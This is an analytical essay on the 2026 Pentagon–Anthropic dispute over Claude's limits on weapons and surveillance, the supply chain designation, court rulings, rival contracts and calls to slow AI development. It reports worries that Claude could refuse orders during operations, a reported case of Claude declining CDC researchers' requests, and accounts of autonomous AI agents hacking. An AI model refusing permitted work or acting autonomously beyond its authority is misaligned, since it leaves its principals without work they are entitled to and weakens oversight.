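Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained each limit in emails to Emil Michael. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. He said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered several times to help the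 department move to another supplier.

### The government's reasons

Hegseth and Michael objected mainly to a company deciding what the military may do within the law. Hegseth told senators that it was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", as quoted in the Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer argued that if a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

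The government also worried that Claude might refuse an order during an operation. It cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had declined some of the researchers' requests. Michael added that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he understood them correctly, calling would be far too slow in an attack that lasts minutes.

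Michael also argued in a memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, so the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He pointed to Anthropic's statements to the press and to an executive who had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

The comparison with Boeing fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Aircraft makers tell air forces how fast and how high a plane can safely fly, and the weapons limit was partly a warning of that sort. The surveillance limit was a judgment about what the law should forbid, which voters normally leave to legislators. The government's objection to that limit is stronger, although Anthropic was only declining to sell a service that the department could buy elsewhere.

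The worry about refusals was probably sincere. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found from records obtained through a lawsuit that the military had also sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. But the incident at the disease-control agency is poor evidence of how Claude would behave in war, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

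### The order, the designation and the courts

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

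Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase the products out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

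That last order targeted the civilian business that had allowed Anthropic to refuse. Over a hundred corporate customers asked the company what the order meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. A large civilian business makes a company less dependent on the Pentagon, but it also gives the government more to threaten. Government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

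Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public and violated its rights to free speech and due process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

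The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with how the department obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

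The two rulings don't conflict because they concern different laws. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the appeals court's case covers interference by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that the second law doesn't require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it does, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more critical of the majority, which relied on the possibility that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a model already in use.

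The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have escaped punishment by refusing quietly. The appeals court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term prompted the designation and that its public advocacy played no part, which implies that other companies would run the same risk even if they refused quietly.

The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s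 Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in early December.

Michael repeated on November 20 that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He told CNBC that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is much broader than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on keeping, according to the undisputed facts before Lin. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Claude's reported use inside Maven during the war with Iran.

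### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. On May 1 the department named seven companies whose AI it would use on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The department later added Oracle. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, reported that the agreements were for "lawful operational use".

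Some of these companies say they obtained protections anyway. OpenAI said it had secured assurances similar to those Anthropic wanted. One company's agreement calls for respect for constitutional rights and human oversight of missions where AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a source in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that several of the companies have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

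Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the wording of the safeguards does matter. If a clause only promises to obey the law, the government gives up nothing by signing it. Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law. But the Pentagon accepted a clause on human oversight from another company, which suggests that it was willing to negotiate on the subject and that the dispute was partly about who would make the final decisions.

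Many employees sided with Anthropic. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting as individuals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Both companies kept their contracts, whereas in 2018 Google's employees had changed the company's policy.

### When a refusal slows an army

When a supplier refuses to sell to a military, the military loses the difference in value between that supplier's product and the next best one, plus the trouble of switching. If the best model is worth 100 to an army and the runner-up is worth 95, the army loses 5 when the best company refuses, plus the trouble of switching. The runner-up can also win the contract, so each refusal makes it more tempting for a competitor to accept.

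For this reason, companies can act as a brake on military use only if nearly all of them refuse military work. If each of five capable suppliers independently had a 60 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 8 percent of the time. In practice, they don't decide independently. Employees might spread a refusal from one company to the next, as the protesters of 2018 hoped. But a government that punishes the first company to refuse gives the other four a reason to accept.

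Even if every company with a closed model refused to supply the military, the effect would be limited as long as good open-weight models existed. By Raschka's measure, a Pentagon limited to American open-weight models would have fallen back about six months in general ability, and perhaps more in hacking. The setback would grow if developers of open models stopped releasing them or joined the refusal.

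Switching takes time. Claude was already part of Maven, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran after the talks failed. But the replacement was well under way within months. By the end of August the department had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, the site that Claude was supposed to join, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic's refusal kept the military from doing anything for long.

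The dispute may even have left companies with less influence. Michael said in May that relying on one supplier would have been irresponsible, and that the department had found several. Two of the new suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, work on open models, which he has called a priority. A company can't take back an open model that an army has downloaded and can modify for itself, whereas it can withdraw a closed model from its next contract.

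Limits in a contract are also hard to enforce. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the military's version of Claude and could not see how the military used it. Training a model to refuse certain tasks restrains its user more directly, which is presumably why the Pentagon asks about refusal rates. But commanders can test models for refusals before choosing one.

A clearly better product gives a company more leverage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Seven weeks earlier the White House had ordered agencies to drop the company, but it now held talks with Amodei about working together on the model. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Michael called Mythos a separate national security matter. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), organizations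 in Anthropic's pilot program reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, and on December 1 the company offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted government cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud.

So an exceptional product can bring a government back to negotiations within weeks. But it didn't get the government to accept Anthropic's two limits. Anthropic wants to support finding flaws in order to fix them, so the government could get Mythos for that purpose without conceding anything about weapons or surveillance.

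### Racing for customers and invoking China

Civilian demand can also speed up military AI. Companies lose business if a competitor releases a better model first, so they rush to develop their own. Because the Pentagon buys the same models, it benefits from this rush without having to ask for it.

Companies also cite the race with China when they argue for policies they want. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI developers from a patchwork of state laws and to let them train on copyrighted work. It warned that Chinese developers could otherwise overtake American ones. Anthropic's proposals for the plan called for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the US should sell chips to China to maintain American leadership. Anthropic and Huang have thus used competition with China to support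 opposite export policies, and Huang's would have helped Nvidia's sales.

Amodei and Huang may well believe what they say about China. But a legislator who hears from several rich companies that the country is in a race will find it harder to vote for a rule that slows those companies down. An official in Beijing who reads the same statements also has some reason to see American AI companies as part of the American war effort.

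Bego describes a broader shift toward "patriotic tech". Silicon Valley companies used to present themselves as global and more or less neutral, but many now present themselves as defenders of American power. Palantir declared in 2026 that the engineering elite has an obligation to take part in national defense. Bego thinks that closer ties between companies and governments will increase distrust between countries, and that both may feel pressed to remove safeguards and rush systems into use because they depend on each other. Bego says the paper's scenarios are speculative, but Hegseth's order to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed is an example of that pressure from the government.

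### Calls to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown that September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. The Indian newspaper Mint linked Amodei's call to repeated accounts of hacking by autonomous AI agents.

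In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI labs, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A company that waits 90 days on its own may lose customers to competitors that don't. A law that made every company wait would remove that risk, so it could work where one company's restraint fails. Competition defeats refusals of military work in the same way, and it may explain why executives who compete fiercely for customers would ask for a common rule.

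The rule would not bind Chinese companies unless the Chinese government adopted a similar one. A single 90-day wait could use up nearly all of America's three-month lead in public models if Chinese developers worked at full speed. That comparison is rough, because the delay would apply only to one use of a model and Chinese progress depends partly on American models. Still, a defense official who cares about the lead would see the delay as a serious drawback. In their letter, employees asked for an international effort, which would address this objection better than a purely American law.

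Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because testing and evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its budget than a small one, but the dangers could still be real. Trump has largely rejected calls for more regulation.

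Others thought that Amodei's conduct undercut the plan. In November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited its February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic could answer that stopping alone would only hand its customers to less careful competitors, but so could every other company in the race.

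None of the proposals was mainly about the military. Slower development would delay the AI that the military gets from the civilian market, but Amodei's plan would still let the Pentagon deploy the models it already had as fast as it liked.

### If civilian demand weakens

Investors became less confident in AI in the fall of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology shares, fell 5.5 percent and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm gains would slow data center construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on November 19, their first day of trading, and fell to about $88 early the next morning.

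Share prices can fall without a fall in demand, and the four largest investors were still planning enormous spending in October. But if customers did cut back, AI companies might look to armed forces for income, and commercial customers would then do less to restrain military use.

The largest companies could not replace their civilian business in this way. If the four cut their planned investment by a tenth, they would spend about $73 billion less, a reduction larger than the administration's 2027 request for all AI and related command systems. Bego puts all private investment in defense in 2025 at more than $48 billion, which is also far less than the cloud companies spend.

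A small contract can determine whether a company close to losing money makes a profit. Suppose a company has civilian revenue of 99, defense revenue of 1 and fixed costs of 90. It can give up the defense work and still make a profit of 9. If civilian revenue falls to 89.5, the same contract turns a loss of 0.5 into a profit of 0.5. Defense still provides only about 1 percent of revenue, but managers would find the contract very hard to refuse. Start-ups without much cash would reach that point well before Alphabet or Microsoft.

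Venture capital investment in defense start-ups was growing before the slump. Those in the United States and Europe raised an estimated $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. In the European Union, venture capital investment in technology with both military and civilian uses rose by about 80 percent in a year, by some estimates. If investors lose patience with civilian AI, they can already move some of their money into defense.

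But weak demand can't explain why the big AI companies first turned to defense. Google dropped its pledge and the four leading developers signed their Pentagon contracts in 2025, while civilian spending was rising fast. Political pressure, competition with each other and a changed view of military work seem to have mattered more. A slump might move companies toward defense faster, but by early December there was no clear evidence that the fall in share prices had changed any company's policy on military work.

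A slump would also reduce the commercial research that armies benefit from for free. If companies trained fewer new models, the Pentagon's suppliers would be more willing to work with it but would have less to offer, and it would have to pay for more of the research itself. Bego expects that a market correction could move effort from the most expensive models to cheaper, open ones, which would help smaller countries catch up. It might also lead governments to prop up companies they consider vital to national security, which would leave those companies in a poor position to restrict what the army does with their AI.
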